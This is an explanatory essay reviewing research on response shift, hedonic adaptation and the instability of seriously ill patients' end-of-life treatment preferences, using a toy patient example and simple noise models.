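Interviews can show what share of people describe a shift, which the pooled statistics cannot. The shares vary widely across the studies that Schick-Makaroff and colleagues reviewed. More than half of Beeken's stem cell transplant recipients described recalibration, and more than half described reprioritization. A shift of some kind appeared in 13 of 46 interviews (28%) after a stroke, and in 14 of 65 patients (22%) in a study of fatigue during cancer treatment.

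Part of the variation probably comes from how much the patients had been through. A stem cell transplant is a long ordeal, whereas most of the 51 cancer patients who showed no shift said they hadn't changed physically. The 14 who did shift also moved in different directions. Looking back, 11 rated some early symptoms as milder than they had at the time, and 6 rated some as worse, including 3 who did both. Averaging their ratings would have cancelled out much of the change.

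Redefining a good life seems to be less common, or at least harder to observe. In a study of spinal cord injury, 9 of 40 people described it. They had found new ways to contribute, new roles in the family or something they thought of as a new job, and they reported the highest quality of life in the study, at 8.28 out of 10. People who showed little or no shift talked about being stuck and about their lost mobility and independence. Redefining their lives may have made the nine happier, or people who already feel well may find it easier to start again.

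The dialysis patients who eventually decided to stop treatment are an especially difficult case. Early on, they described themselves as thriving. Later they were surviving, but still did not question the need for dialysis. They and their relatives began to discuss whether to continue only when the patients could no longer do much.

Schick-Makaroff and colleagues class this as reprioritization, and staying alive may indeed have come to matter less to these patients. But they may also have wanted the same things all along, such as time with their family and some independence, and found that dialysis no longer provided them. The original researchers' account partly supports the second reading, since they write that patients began to doubt the treatment when their lives no longer fitted their values. In the toy model, the scores would have fallen while the weights stayed the same, so a patient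 can reverse a decision about life and death without any change in what she values.

Researchers in 10 of the 14 studies mentioned other possible explanations for what they had heard:

- Patients misremembered how they had been, or couldn't put their experience into words.
- They wanted to make a good impression. Of 24 patients with small-cell lung cancer, 15 gave fatigue scores that did not match what they said in the interview, and the researchers put this down partly to self-presentation.
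- They left things out of their answers that the researchers had expected them to include. Men treated for prostate cancer readily described sexual and urinary problems when asked about them, but had ignored these problems when rating their health, because they didn't think of them as matters of health.

None of this rules out response shift, and several explanations can apply to the same patient. A more serious limitation is that Schick-Makaroff and colleagues included only studies with response shift as a major focus, and left out those that mentioned it only in the results or discussion. They report that all 14 studies found evidence of it, although they also describe one, by Topp's team, as inconclusive. Researchers who set out to find response shift will probably ask about it, listen for it and use the term for what they hear. The review is good evidence that such changes happen and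 of what they are like, but it cannot show how common they are among seriously ill people.

### How cancer patients rate other people's illness

Very few studies of response shift deal with people near the end of life. In *Assessment of quality of life in cancer patients using anchoring vignettes*, Hinz, Wedding and colleagues (2025) compared 152 cancer patients in palliative care with 535 other cancer patients and 1,229 members of the German public, matched by age and sex. Everyone rated their own health from 0 to 100, then rated two fictional patients. Patient A has trouble with stairs, sometimes uses a wheelchair and has tolerable pain, but is in good spirits. Patient B gets around without help but has unexplained back pain, distrusts his doctors and sees no hope for his health.

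| Average rating | Palliative patients | Other cancer patients | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own health | 50.5 | 60.5 | 67.6 |
| Patient A | 49.4 | 51.4 | 42.4 |
| Patient B | 41.1 | 41.2 | 44.6 |

Both groups of cancer patients rated Patient A as healthier than the public did. Hinz and colleagues take this to mean that cancer patients tolerate more physical illness before calling someone unhealthy, so their self-ratings understate how ill they are. The palliative patients rated their own health 17 points lower than the public rated theirs. The gap grows to 24 points when each group's self-rating is compared with its rating of Patient A.

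Hinz and colleagues expected the effect to be stronger in palliative care, but it was not. They suggest that people change their frame of reference when they first face a life-threatening disease and not again as it advances. Their cross-sectional study can't establish this because it surveyed each person only once and couldn't track changes in their standards. The groups also came from different places, and the palliative patients came from an outpatient clinic, which few people in their last weeks would attend.

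Cancer patients rated Patient B as slightly less healthy than the public did, which is not what we would expect if they had simply become more lenient. In the palliative group, though, the difference was small enough to be chance. Hinz and colleagues conclude that response shift affects mainly physical health. But cancer patients may have come to give more weight to a person's state of mind, which might explain why they rated Patient A higher than the public did and Patient B lower. For example, if Patient A scores 3 for body and 8 for mind, and Patient B scores 6 and 2, then moving from a 60:40 weighting in favour of the body to 60:40 in favour of the mind raises A from 5.0 to 6.0 and lowers B from 4.4 to 3.6. Cancer patients may also know more than healthy people about living with a wheelchair.

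### Are the high ratings real?

Many people with serious illnesses and disabilities rate their lives highly. In *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities and found that 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent, although most outsiders would think their daily lives undesirable. According to *The silver linings of Parkinson's disease*, those with high ratings tended to focus on what they could still do, new ways of coping and being an inspiration to others. Those with low ratings often mentioned pain and fatigue. The pattern also appears in ratings of health. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* describes an earlier study in which over 70% of stroke survivors, most of them with some remaining disability, rated their health as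 good or excellent.

There are three ways to explain such ratings. The patients may feel as well as they say. They may feel worse, but use a more lenient scale or put on a brave face. Or they may be answering a different question from the one outsiders have in mind. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the motor neurone disease ALS and a feeding tube, argues for the third explanation. The people in this study seemed to take their disabilities as given and report the good things they still experienced, rather than weigh the good in their lives against the bad, as Albrecht and Devlieger thought people do. If so, patients who give a high rating may have left their losses out of it, rather than judged them to be small.

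Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking people how they feel at the moment instead of how their lives are going. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, the devices beeped at random times to prompt participants to rate their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

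| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The patients' mood was slightly lower than the healthy people's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study was large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.23, so a smaller difference may exist. Healthy people badly misjudged dialysis and expected to be unhappy on average. The patients made a similar mistake about being healthy. They thought that if they had never been ill, they would be much happier, with a mood well above that of the healthy people.

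Only about a third of the eligible patients agreed to take part, but those who declined gave a similar average (0.74) when asked about a typical week, so the volunteers were probably not much more cheerful than the rest. Asking about the present moment leaves little room for faulty memory. But Riis and colleagues admit that it does not rule out recalibration, because a patient may now call a feeling "very pleasant" that she would once have called "slightly pleasant."

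Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe attempts to check for this and other sources of error. They and their colleagues telephoned people with Parkinson's disease to find out whether patients claim to be happier than they are. They told half that the call came from the patients' own clinic and half that it came from university researchers surveying people in the area. The two groups reported the same satisfaction with life.

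To test for recalibration, researchers asked people with diabetes or emphysema, and people with neither, to rate 26 other circumstances, from dandruff and a long commute to quadriplegia. If the patients had become more lenient, they should have rated these higher too, but they did not. They also ranked their own condition as less bad, compared with the other circumstances, than healthy people did, and moving every rating up or down cannot change a ranking. Recalibration does occur, since older and younger people take "perfect health" to mean different things. But Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that it does not explain away the patients' happiness. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* likewise concludes that it can't be the main reason why patients rate their lives higher than healthy people expect.

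This doesn't fit well with the German vignettes, where cancer patients did rate someone else's physical illness more leniently. The results may differ because people were rating different things. Cancer patients have probably learned something about wheelchairs and stairs from their illness, but people with diabetes wouldn't learn much about long commutes from theirs.

### Adapting over time

The dialysis study compared sick people with healthy ones, so it measured patients only after they had adapted. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) followed patients who had just had surgery that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, usually a colostomy. It surveyed them one week, one month and six months after they left hospital. The change was permanent for 30 patients, while 41 could hope to have it reversed.

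Satisfaction with life, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose from 4.06 to 4.52 among patients whose operation was permanent. Among those who might have the operation reversed, it fell from 4.44 to 3.95, but the change was not statistically significant. The two groups reported similar trouble with symptoms such as leaking bags. Smith and colleagues think that hope makes it harder to adapt. People may put off the pain of accepting a loss while it might still be undone, or keep comparing their present life with the better one they expect.

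The evidence is suggestive but thin. Anatomy mostly determines which operation a patient gets, so the groups were not random, and only 33 patients gave usable ratings at both the start and the end. Recalibration could also be involved. Another question asked patients to place themselves on a ladder whose top rung was the best possible life *for them*. Patients with permanent colostomies rose from 5.57 to 6.89, a larger rise than on the satisfaction scale even after adjusting for the spread of answers on each. Someone who learns that her colostomy is permanent may lower her idea of the best life open to her, and so place herself higher on the ladder without feeling any better.

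Not everyone adapts. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites studies in which some people's well-being declined for years after they became disabled, with steeper falls among those who were young or old at the time than among the middle-aged. Pain may also be an exception to the usual pattern. In *A REVERSAL IN THE PUBLIC/PATIENT DISCREPANCY*, Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) found that pain patients valued life with pain less than people without pain did. An assistant should not infer from dialysis patients' adaptation that a patient in pain will adapt too.

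### The dispute over the term

These findings help explain why Ubel and colleagues wanted to abandon the term "response shift." Ubel and his co-author Smith had worked on the dialysis and colostomy studies and had come to believe that most of the patients' happiness was real. If they are right, researchers who correct for a rise in ratings as a measurement error may remove a real improvement from their results.

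In *An opportunity to refine our understanding of "response shift"*, Reeve (2010) replied that dropping the term had no advantage for the time being, because it was well known and had changed how researchers thought about measuring quality of life over time. He welcomed the criticism as a chance to define the term better. Some other defenders conceded that researchers often used it as a catch-all for results they couldn't explain. According to *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic*, the US National Research Council later distinguished, much as Ubel had, between real change through adaptation and error through recalibration, but kept "response shift" as the name for both.

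Separating these two helps in deciding whether a treatment has made people feel better, but it helps less in working out what a patient wants. "Adaptation" can mean that her mood has recovered, that her priorities have changed, or both. The most important finding from the colostomy and dialysis research is that mood can recover without priorities changing.

### As happy as before, and still wanting health back

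Loewenstein and Ubel describe a time trade-off study in which colostomy patients imagined that they had ten years left to live and said how much of that time they would give up to live the rest with normal bowel function. The median answer was 18 months, or 15%, although these patients' moods were similar to those of people without colostomies. In a much older study, many dialysis patients were willing to give up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys.

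So a patient can be as happy as before and still be willing to give up years of life to get her health back. Her happiness shows that she has adapted emotionally, but she may still want what she lost.

One explanation is that patients care about things other than how they feel. Illness limits what people can do, and they may mind this even if they enjoy what they can still do. People also care how their lives go as a whole. In another study that Loewenstein and Ubel describe, people said how much healthy life they would give up for a better final month, such as one with less pain or more support for the family. Three-quarters would give up some time in at least one case, and the median trade was over seven months of healthy life for that one better month.

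But the patients may also be making a mistake. The dialysis patients overestimated how much happier they would have been without kidney disease, and someone who expects too much from a cure will give up too much for it. Loewenstein and Ubel have some evidence that this is not the whole explanation. People gave higher ratings to life with paraplegia or an amputated leg after thinking about how their feelings had faded following good and bad events in their own lives. In a later experiment, however, correcting people's forecasts of happiness this way had no significant effect on how much time they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid paraplegia, amputation, a colostomy or chronic pain. The participants were imagining these conditions, though, and people who live with one might respond differently.

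The trade-offs may also change with experience. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 people who had or had once had a colostomy, and 567 members of the public. Current patients valued life with a colostomy much more highly than the public did. The 100 former patients, who had normal bowel function again, valued it about as little as people who had never had one. The researchers suspect that former patients misremembered their experience and relied on a general belief about how colostomies affect people's lives. It is also possible that people come to accept whatever condition they have, but only while they have it. *It must be awful for them* suggests that neither patients nor healthy people need be wrong, because healthy people see the illness as a loss of the health they have, while patients judge it as people who already have it.

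An assistant that saw Marta's rating return to 7.6 would do better to ask what she would give up to walk again than to assume she no longer minds about walking and stop mentioning the rehabilitation clinic. If she would still give up 18 months of the next ten years, as she would have when she first fell ill, her recovered happiness has not changed this preference. If she would now give up only three months, walking may matter less to her than it did, or time may matter more, and the assistant would have to ask her which.

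## How stable are seriously ill patients' treatment choices?

What Marta would give up to walk again may change from one month to the next. This matters because doctors often ask patients about treatment long before a decision is needed, then rely on the answer. Two systematic reviews, published eleven years apart, reached opposite conclusions about how stable these answers are.

In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) found 24 studies that asked people about their wishes more than once and published enough data to show how often the answers stayed the same. In 17 of the 24, more than 70% of preferences were stable. In *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reviewed 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of the 25, at least half of the patients changed their goals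 or preferences.

These results are closer than they sound, since fewer than half of the patients changed their preferences in the other 15 studies. Most of the disagreement seems to come from how the reviewers counted. The newer review covers only people with serious illnesses, whereas the older one included healthier older adults, but this doesn't explain the difference because Auriemma and colleagues found that seriously ill people had more stable preferences.

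### What counts as a change

Auriemma and colleagues accepted either the share of people whose choices stayed the same or the share of answers that did as a measure of stability. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if she changed at least once during the study. Suppose a patient says in March whether she would want each of five treatments, and in September she changes one answer. Four-fifths of her answers are stable, but Murali and colleagues would count her as unstable.

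In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people rated the importance of six aims, including extending life, being comfortable and staying out of hospital, up to three times over 24 weeks. Ratings for extending life were the least stable, staying the same in 61% of participants, compared with 80% to 86% for the other aims. If the ratings had changed independently of each other, only about 24% of participants would have kept all six the same. The changes probably cluster in the same people, which would make the share higher, but it could still be well below the figure for any single aim.

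When a study reported several rates of change, Murali and colleagues used the highest. This pushes the result up even if the treatments don't differ. For example, if a study asks 50 patients about five treatments, and the true rate of change is 18% for each, the five measured rates will scatter around 18% by chance, and the highest will average about 24%. However, a few of the studies counted patients who dropped out as stable, which biases the result downward.

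The number of assessments also varied between studies, from two to seven. Among the 15 studies that Murali and colleagues rated as good, each extra assessment was associated with a 7-percentage-point increase in the share of patients who changed their preferences (confidence interval 2 to 12 points). They conclude that preferences are highly dynamic and that researchers who ask only once or twice miss many of the changes. They may be right, but a patient whose wishes never changed would also be more likely to be recorded as changing if she were asked more often, because she would have more chances to give an answer that didn't match her wishes.

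### How often noise looks like a change of mind

Suppose a patient with fixed wishes answers the same yes-or-no question *n* times, and each answer has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. She appears stable only if all her answers are right or all of them are wrong, so

chance of at least one apparent change = 1 − 0.9ⁿ − 0.1ⁿ

| Times asked | Unchanging patients who appear to change |
|---|---|
| 2 | 18% |
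| 3 | 27% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 7 | 52% |

If researchers asked each patient twice, they would report that 82% were stable, much like the studies in the 2014 review. They would report that most patients had changed their minds if they asked seven times, even though nobody's wishes had changed in either case.

The figure rises by 34 points between two askings and seven, or just under 7 points for each extra asking, which is almost exactly the slope that Murali and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, because their confidence interval is wide. Real changes would also become more visible with more askings, but lasting changes should accumulate with time as well, and the length of follow-up made no visible difference (a coefficient of 0.00 per month). This is only a hint that much of the measured change is noise or passing states, because there were just 15 studies and they differed widely.

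An error rate of one in ten on a life-and-death question is in line with what researchers find when they repeat a question soon afterwards. *Test-retest reliabilities of two treatment-preference instruments in measuring utilities* interviewed 20 cancer patients and 20 radiotherapy technicians in weeks 2 and 4 of radiotherapy. Agreement between the two interviews, measured by weighted kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), ranged from 0.38 to 0.69. For a yes-or-no question on which people divide evenly, an error rate of one in ten gives a kappa of 0.64, and a kappa of 0.38 implies that nearly one answer in five is wrong. The comparison is rough, since these instruments measured how strongly people preferred an option, and a few patients may have changed their minds between interviews.

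Error rates will also differ between people. Someone with a firm view will rarely choose the option they don't prefer, whereas someone who is almost indifferent may choose either option each time. With her old priorities, Marta would pick the rehabilitation clinic over treatment at home about 60% of the time, so if someone asked her twice, she would appear to change her mind in 48% of cases. Murali and colleagues describe a trial consistent with this, in which patients with no clear preference about where to die were the most likely to change, and those who wanted to die at home were the least likely.

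### Following individual patients

A group average can stay the same while many individual patients change their preferences. This happened in a study of Dutch outpatients with advanced lung disease, heart failure or kidney failure, one of the ten studies in which at least half of the patients changed. Researchers visited them at the start and after 4, 8 and 12 months, and 206 completed the year. The share willing to accept life-sustaining treatment stayed flat throughout, yet about two-thirds of the patients changed their preferences at least once, so about as many must have moved towards accepting treatment as away from it.

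Random errors would also produce this pattern, because they too cancel out in the average. But if one in ten answers to a single yes-or-no question were wrong, only 34% of patients would appear to change over four visits. About one in four answers would have to be wrong for two-thirds of patients to appear to change. So either the questions were unusually hard to answer consistently, or many of these patients really did want different things at different visits.

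Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues (2019), in *The stability of treatment preferences among patients with advanced cancer*, studied people much closer to death. The 104 patients had cancer that had progressed despite chemotherapy, and their oncologists expected them to live for six months at most. After an appointment about their latest scan, the patients said whether they preferred treatment that extended life as much as possible, even with more pain, or care that relieved pain as much as possible, even if they didn't live as long. They answered again at up to three monthly interviews.

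At the start, 53% preferred longer life and 47% preferred comfort. A month later, 20 patients (19%) had switched, 9 in one direction and 11 in the other. Over the whole follow-up, 33 patients (32%) switched at least once, including one who went from comfort to longer life, back to comfort, and then to longer life again.

Jabbarian and colleagues emphasize that two-thirds of the patients were stable. Thirty patients gave two answers, 30 gave three and 44 gave four. If nobody had changed their mind but one answer in ten was an error, about 29 patients would still have appeared to switch, close to the 33 who did. The answers alone therefore can't show which of the 33, if any, changed their minds.

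A study in Singapore found almost as much change as the Dutch one. Researchers at Duke-NUS Medical School interviewed 200 patients with advanced heart failure every four months for two years, and 64% changed their preference about end-of-life care.

| Patients | Times asked | Changed at least once | Expected from noise of one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced cancer, first month (Jabbarian and colleagues) | 2 | 19% | 18% |
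| The same patients, whole follow-up | 2 to 4 | 32% | 28% |
| Dutch outpatients with organ failure | 4 | about 67% | 34% |
| Heart failure in Singapore (Duke-NUS) | up to 7 | 64% | up to 52% |

Another study used a stricter test. Researchers interviewed 189 people aged 60 or over who lived at home with advanced cancer, heart failure or lung disease, at least every four months for up to two years. They looked for reversals, in which a person became more willing to accept treatment and then less willing, or the other way round. A single lasting change cannot produce this pattern. Still, 35% of participants reversed on whether they would undergo burdensome treatment for a chance to avoid death, 48% on whether they would risk physical disability, and 49% on whether they would risk cognitive disability.

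Reversals were more common in people whose health went up and down, but they were also common in those whose health was steady. The researchers concluded that such preferences are influenced by transient factors and do not represent stable core values. Random errors in people's answers could also account for some of the reversals. If one in ten answers to a yes-or-no question were wrong, 18% of people whose preferences never changed would appear to reverse over four interviews, and 40% would over seven.

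The results are very different when researchers ask people whether their own views have changed. *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018) followed more than 5,000 Dutch people with an advance directive, a document stating a person's treatment wishes for a time when they cannot decide. Every eighteen months, those who had been through an event such as an illness, a bereavement or a birth said whether it had changed their views about the end of life. In each round, at most 1.6% said it had, and at most 1.9% were unsure.

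Van Wijmen and colleagues think this largely answers the objection that preferences are too unstable for advance directives to be useful. But their participants belonged either to a right-to-die association or to a Christian patients' association, so many probably already had firm views, and a large minority had no disease. The question also relies on people noticing that they have changed. In the same rounds, 6% to 10% of the right-to-die members who had been through such an event had altered their directive or written a new one, although some may only have been adding detail. Asking people whether they have changed probably misses some changes, while comparing their old and new answers probably finds too many.

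### The will to live, twice a day

Interviews months apart can't show how quickly a preference changes. *Will to live in the terminally ill* (Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues, 1999) reports far more frequent measurements of the will to live, which is closely related to treatment choices. Of 585 cancer patients admitted to palliative care, 168 were well enough to take part and agreed to. Twice a day while in hospital, they marked the strength of their will to live on a 100 mm line, along with their pain, nausea, breathlessness, anxiety, depression and other symptoms.

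| Time between ratings | Average of each patient's largest change |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 33.1 mm |
| 24 hours | 35.8 mm |
| 7 days | 48.8 mm |
| 30 days | 68.0 mm |

The median change, by contrast, was under 10 mm for every interval. A typical patient's will to live was therefore about the same from one rating to the next, but at some point it moved by a third of the scale within half a day. Whether that counts as stable depends on the doctor's purpose. The median is somewhat reassuring if the doctor wants to know a patient's usual outlook, but the largest change is a concern if the doctor asks only once, about something irreversible.

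The largest change has the same problem as "any change at least once", because it grows with the number of ratings. If a patient's marks varied only at random, with a typical change of 10 mm, the largest 12-hour change during a two-week stay would average about 34 mm, so the 12-hour figure could be mostly noise. But the largest change was twice as big when the ratings were 30 days apart. Random variation would not cause that, so at least some patients' will to live must really have changed. Depression, anxiety, breathlessness and a poor sense of well-being were the main predictors, and their relative importance changed as death approached.

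*Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases* (Julião, Antunes and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 107 palliative care inpatients in Portugal and Spain, most of whom had cancer. The patients rated their will to live from 0 to 10 once a day for 30 days, and the researchers fitted a straight line to each patient's ratings. By this measure, will to live was consistently strong in 54% of the patients, moderate in 17% and weak in 4%. It declined in 22% and grew in 3%.

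Three-quarters of these patients had a "sustained" will to live, but the term covered any slope of up to about 0.1 points a day, or 3 points over the month. A straight line also cannot show swings, so a patient whose rating went from 2 to 8 and back every few days would have a slope near zero and count as sustained. The study is better evidence about where patients' ratings end up than about how much they vary along the way. Ratings of the will to live again tended to be worse when symptoms were worse (a moderate correlation of 0.57 with the total symptom score).

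### Choices before and after depression

If depression alters what people choose, their choices should shift when it lifts. Ganzini, Lee and colleagues (1994) tested this in *The effect of depression treatment on elderly patients' preferences*, a study of 43 older people with major depression. The patients said which life-sustaining treatments they would want in their present health and in two imagined illnesses, both on admission to a psychiatric unit and at discharge. At discharge, 24 were in remission.

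Most patients did not want more treatment after their depression remitted, but 11 of the 43 (26%) wanted clearly more. These patients had initially been more severely depressed, more hopeless, and more likely to overestimate the risks of treatment and underestimate its benefits. Ganzini and colleagues concluded that people with mild or moderate depression are unlikely to change their treatment choices when it lifts, and that severely depressed people should put off writing an advance directive.

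*Major depression and refusal of life-sustaining medical treatment in the elderly* (Hooper, Vaughan and colleagues, 1996) found a larger effect in 22 older Australians, most of them moderately depressed. Among the 18 whose depression eased, the average number of treatments wanted rose from 6.4 to 9.6 out of 14. About two-thirds of this rise came from choices about an imagined illness with a good chance of recovery. When the chance of recovery was uncertain, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant.

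Hooper and colleagues suggest several reasons for the disagreement. Ganzini's team counted only increases of three or more treatments, so a patient who went from wanting six to wanting eight would have counted as unchanged. They also repeated the interview after an average of about 25 days, compared with 88 in Hooper's study, and choices may take longer to recover than mood. Four-fifths of Ganzini's patients were men, while four-fifths of Hooper's were women. *The effect of recovery from depression on preferences for life-sustaining therapy* (Lee and Ganzini, 1994), an earlier study of older veterans in hospital, also found no increase in the treatments patients wanted after mild or moderate depression, so what happens after moderate depression remains unsettled.

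These studies are small, and most of their participants were imagining illnesses they did not have. Hooper's study also lacked a comparison group, so something other than the recovery may have changed the answers. Random error is unlikely to explain the result, though, because it would raise some people's totals and lower others', not add three treatments to the average. The result is some of the better evidence that a temporary state can change what people say they want.

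Depression is not the only factor linked to losing the will to live. According to PsychiatryOnline's *Psychological Factors Outweigh Physical in Patients' Will to Live*, a later study led by Chochinov found that the main factors were hopelessness, loss of dignity and distress about being a burden.

### What else moves choices

Murali and colleagues collected the circumstances that went with changes in their 25 studies.

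| Circumstance | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| Recent stay in hospital | Patients were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home (one study) |
| Poorer well-being | In one study, patients were more likely to switch to wanting to die in an institution; in another, they were less likely to change at all |
| Hopelessness | Patients moved towards quality of life and away from longer life (one study) |
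| Psychological distress | Patients were more likely to switch their preferred place of death, either to home or to an institution (one study) |
| Depression | Patients were more likely to switch between extending life and living comfortably; the direction was not reported (one study) |
| Mistaken beliefs about prognosis | Patients were more likely to change in three of four studies, and in one of these they moved towards aggressive treatment |

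Most rows of this table depend on a single study. Murali and colleagues call changes in health, emotion and understanding the "key drivers" of instability, but the studies mostly show that these changes occur alongside changes in preferences. Worsening disease could cause both the distress and the changed preferences. Earlier findings are mixed. Auriemma and colleagues found no consistent link between changes in health and changes in preferences in the nine studies that had looked for one. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment*, 86% of participants kept the same preferences. A hospital stay had no effect, but a relative's death or an increase in illness did.

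None of the studies that checked found a link between age or gender and the stability of patients' choices. In four trials, patients took part in advance care planning between assessments, which means they thought about and recorded their wishes for future treatment. This did not affect how often they changed their choices in any of the trials. Auriemma and colleagues had found that choices were more stable among people who had done such planning, but those people had chosen to do it and may have been surer of their wishes in the first place.

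Several of these circumstances are temporary. Duke-NUS explains the changes in its heart failure patients' choices by saying that people decide on future care according to how they feel at the time. Psychologists call this projection bias, the tendency to assume that one's present preferences will persist. A patient asked on a day when she can breathe easily may accept a treatment she would refuse a week later, and she may be equally confident both times. A single question, however well timed, is not enough to distinguish a temporary state from a lasting change. The next section covers how to tell them apart.

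### When a belief changes and the values don't

A hospital stay may also change a patient's mind by teaching her something, such as what a ventilator is like or that the nurses were too busy to come at night. Mistaken beliefs about prognosis can also affect treatment choices, and many patients have them. Oncologists judged that all of Jabbarian's patients had six months or less to live, but half of the patients did not describe themselves as terminally ill. Jabbarian and colleagues cite earlier work by Weeks and others, in which patients with metastatic cancer tended to overestimate their chances, and those who expected to live at least six months were more likely to want life-prolonging treatment.

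Jabbarian's patients were also more likely to switch in the first month if they did not see themselves as terminally ill. Of these patients, 14 out of 48 (29%) switched, compared with 6 out of 48 (12.5%) of those who saw themselves as terminally ill. It would make sense for people who have yet to learn how ill they are to have less settled wishes. But the result is fragile. It only just reached statistical significance, and none of the other ten characteristics tested did. Even if all eleven were irrelevant and independent of one another, there would be a 43% chance that at least one would reach significance.

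The toy model shows how a corrected belief can reverse a choice. Suppose Marta still has her old weights of 0.6 for mobility and 0.4 for family. She believes the rehabilitation clinic would leave her mobility at 5, which makes the clinic worth 5.4, compared with 5.0 for treatment at home. Then her doctor explains that people with lungs like hers usually reach only 4. This lowers the clinic's value to 4.8, so she now prefers treatment at home.

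| What Marta believes about the clinic | Clinic | Home | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would leave her mobility at 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4 | 5.0 | Clinic |
| It would leave her mobility at 4 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8 | 5.0 | Home |

Her values haven't changed, but she now chooses home, just as she would if her family had come to matter more to her. Unlike a passing state, the change may well last, so she would give the same answer in June as in March. Yet if a new drug could bring her mobility back up to 5, she would want the clinic again. An assistant that had recorded "no longer cares much about walking" would give her the wrong advice. It could have avoided this by asking what she expected the clinic to do for her.

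Researchers have rarely asked patients this sort of question more than once. In *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025) analysed 39 studies of how older people's wishes develop. Of the studies that followed people over time, 26 used only quantitative measures, three used only interviews or similar methods, and four combined the two. More than half of the preference measures concerned treatments, and Robinson and colleagues think researchers have focused on treatments at the expense of what matters most to patients.

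Murali and colleagues included broader goals, such as extending life or reducing pain, and report that these changed about as often as preferences for particular treatments. Even these goals depend on beliefs as well as values. Someone may stop aiming for a longer life because she cares less about it, or because she has learned that medicine can't extend her life.

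## How can a lasting change be told from a passing state?

Suppose Marta asked in March to go to the rehabilitation clinic. In September, in severe pain, she asks for treatment at home instead. Her priorities may have changed, the pain may have put her off the journey, or she may have misunderstood the question. She would say the same thing in each case, so her doctor or assistant needs other evidence to tell which explanation is right.

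### Splitting an answer into parts

Psychologists have a similar problem when they want to know whether someone is an anxious person or is only anxious today. Many of them use latent state-trait theory, which starts from the idea that observations "never happen in a situational vacuum", as *A theory of states and traits* puts it. The theory divides each answer into three parts. In the notation of *Analyzing latent state-trait and multiple-indicator latent growth curve models*, slightly simplified, the answer Y at time t is

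Yₜ = ξₜ + ζₜ + εₜ

where ξ is the stable part (the trait), ζ is the state part and ε is error.

*A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* defines trait, state and error exactly. If Marta could answer the same question many times in the same situation without remembering her earlier answers, the error (ε) in any one answer would be its difference from the average of them all. If she could also answer in every situation she might be in at that time, such as in pain, rested, alone or with her family, her average across all of these would be the trait (ξ). The state part (ζ) is the amount by which her present situation moves her away from that average. The trait belongs to a person at a particular time, so it can change. A lasting change is a change in ξ, while a passing state affects ζ.

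Two answers are not enough to separate these parts. If Marta rates the importance of walking 60 out of 100 in March and 40 in September, the drop of 20 points is the sum of the changes in ξ, ζ and ε. Any three numbers that add up to −20 fit equally well. Asking more precisely would not help, because there would still be one equation with three unknowns.

Asking extra questions on the same day helps to isolate the error. *The stable component of maternal depressive symptoms*, a nine-year study, used two matched halves of a depression questionnaire, since a bad day affects both halves but a slip affects only one. Suppose that in a large group the answers have a variance of 100, two matched questions on the same day have a covariance of 80, and answers months apart have a covariance of 50. If nobody's trait changes and each state has cleared before the next interview, traits account for 50 of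 the variance, states for 30 (80 − 50) and error for 20 (100 − 80). *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory* calls the trait's share "consistency" (here 0.5) and the state's share "occasion-specificity" (0.3). Their sum, 0.8, is the question's reliability.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021) explain in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* that researchers need at least three interviews to find out whether changes last. Their reasoning is easiest to follow with patients who gave one answer twice and the other once.

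| Three answers | Odd one out | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, home, home | First | A lasting change, or a state or slip at the first interview |
| Clinic, home, clinic | Second | A state or slip at the second interview |
| Clinic, clinic, home | Third | A lasting change, or a state or slip at the third interview |

If all the changes were temporary and equally likely at each interview, about a third of these patients would fall in each row. A single lasting change can't put a patient in the middle row, so a shortage of patients there is evidence that some changes lasted. It doesn't identify which patients in the other rows had lasting changes.

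Vaisey and Kiley used a fuller version of this test on 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, with interviews about two years apart. Of the 536 sets of answers, 71% fitted a model in which people have settled views and depart from them only temporarily. Another 16% fitted a model with lasting changes, and the rest were inconclusive. Answers about whether there was a gun in the home consistently fitted the lasting-change model better, which supports the test because a gun normally stays in a home until someone gets rid of it. Vaisey and Kiley conclude that we should assume a changed answer is not a permanent change.

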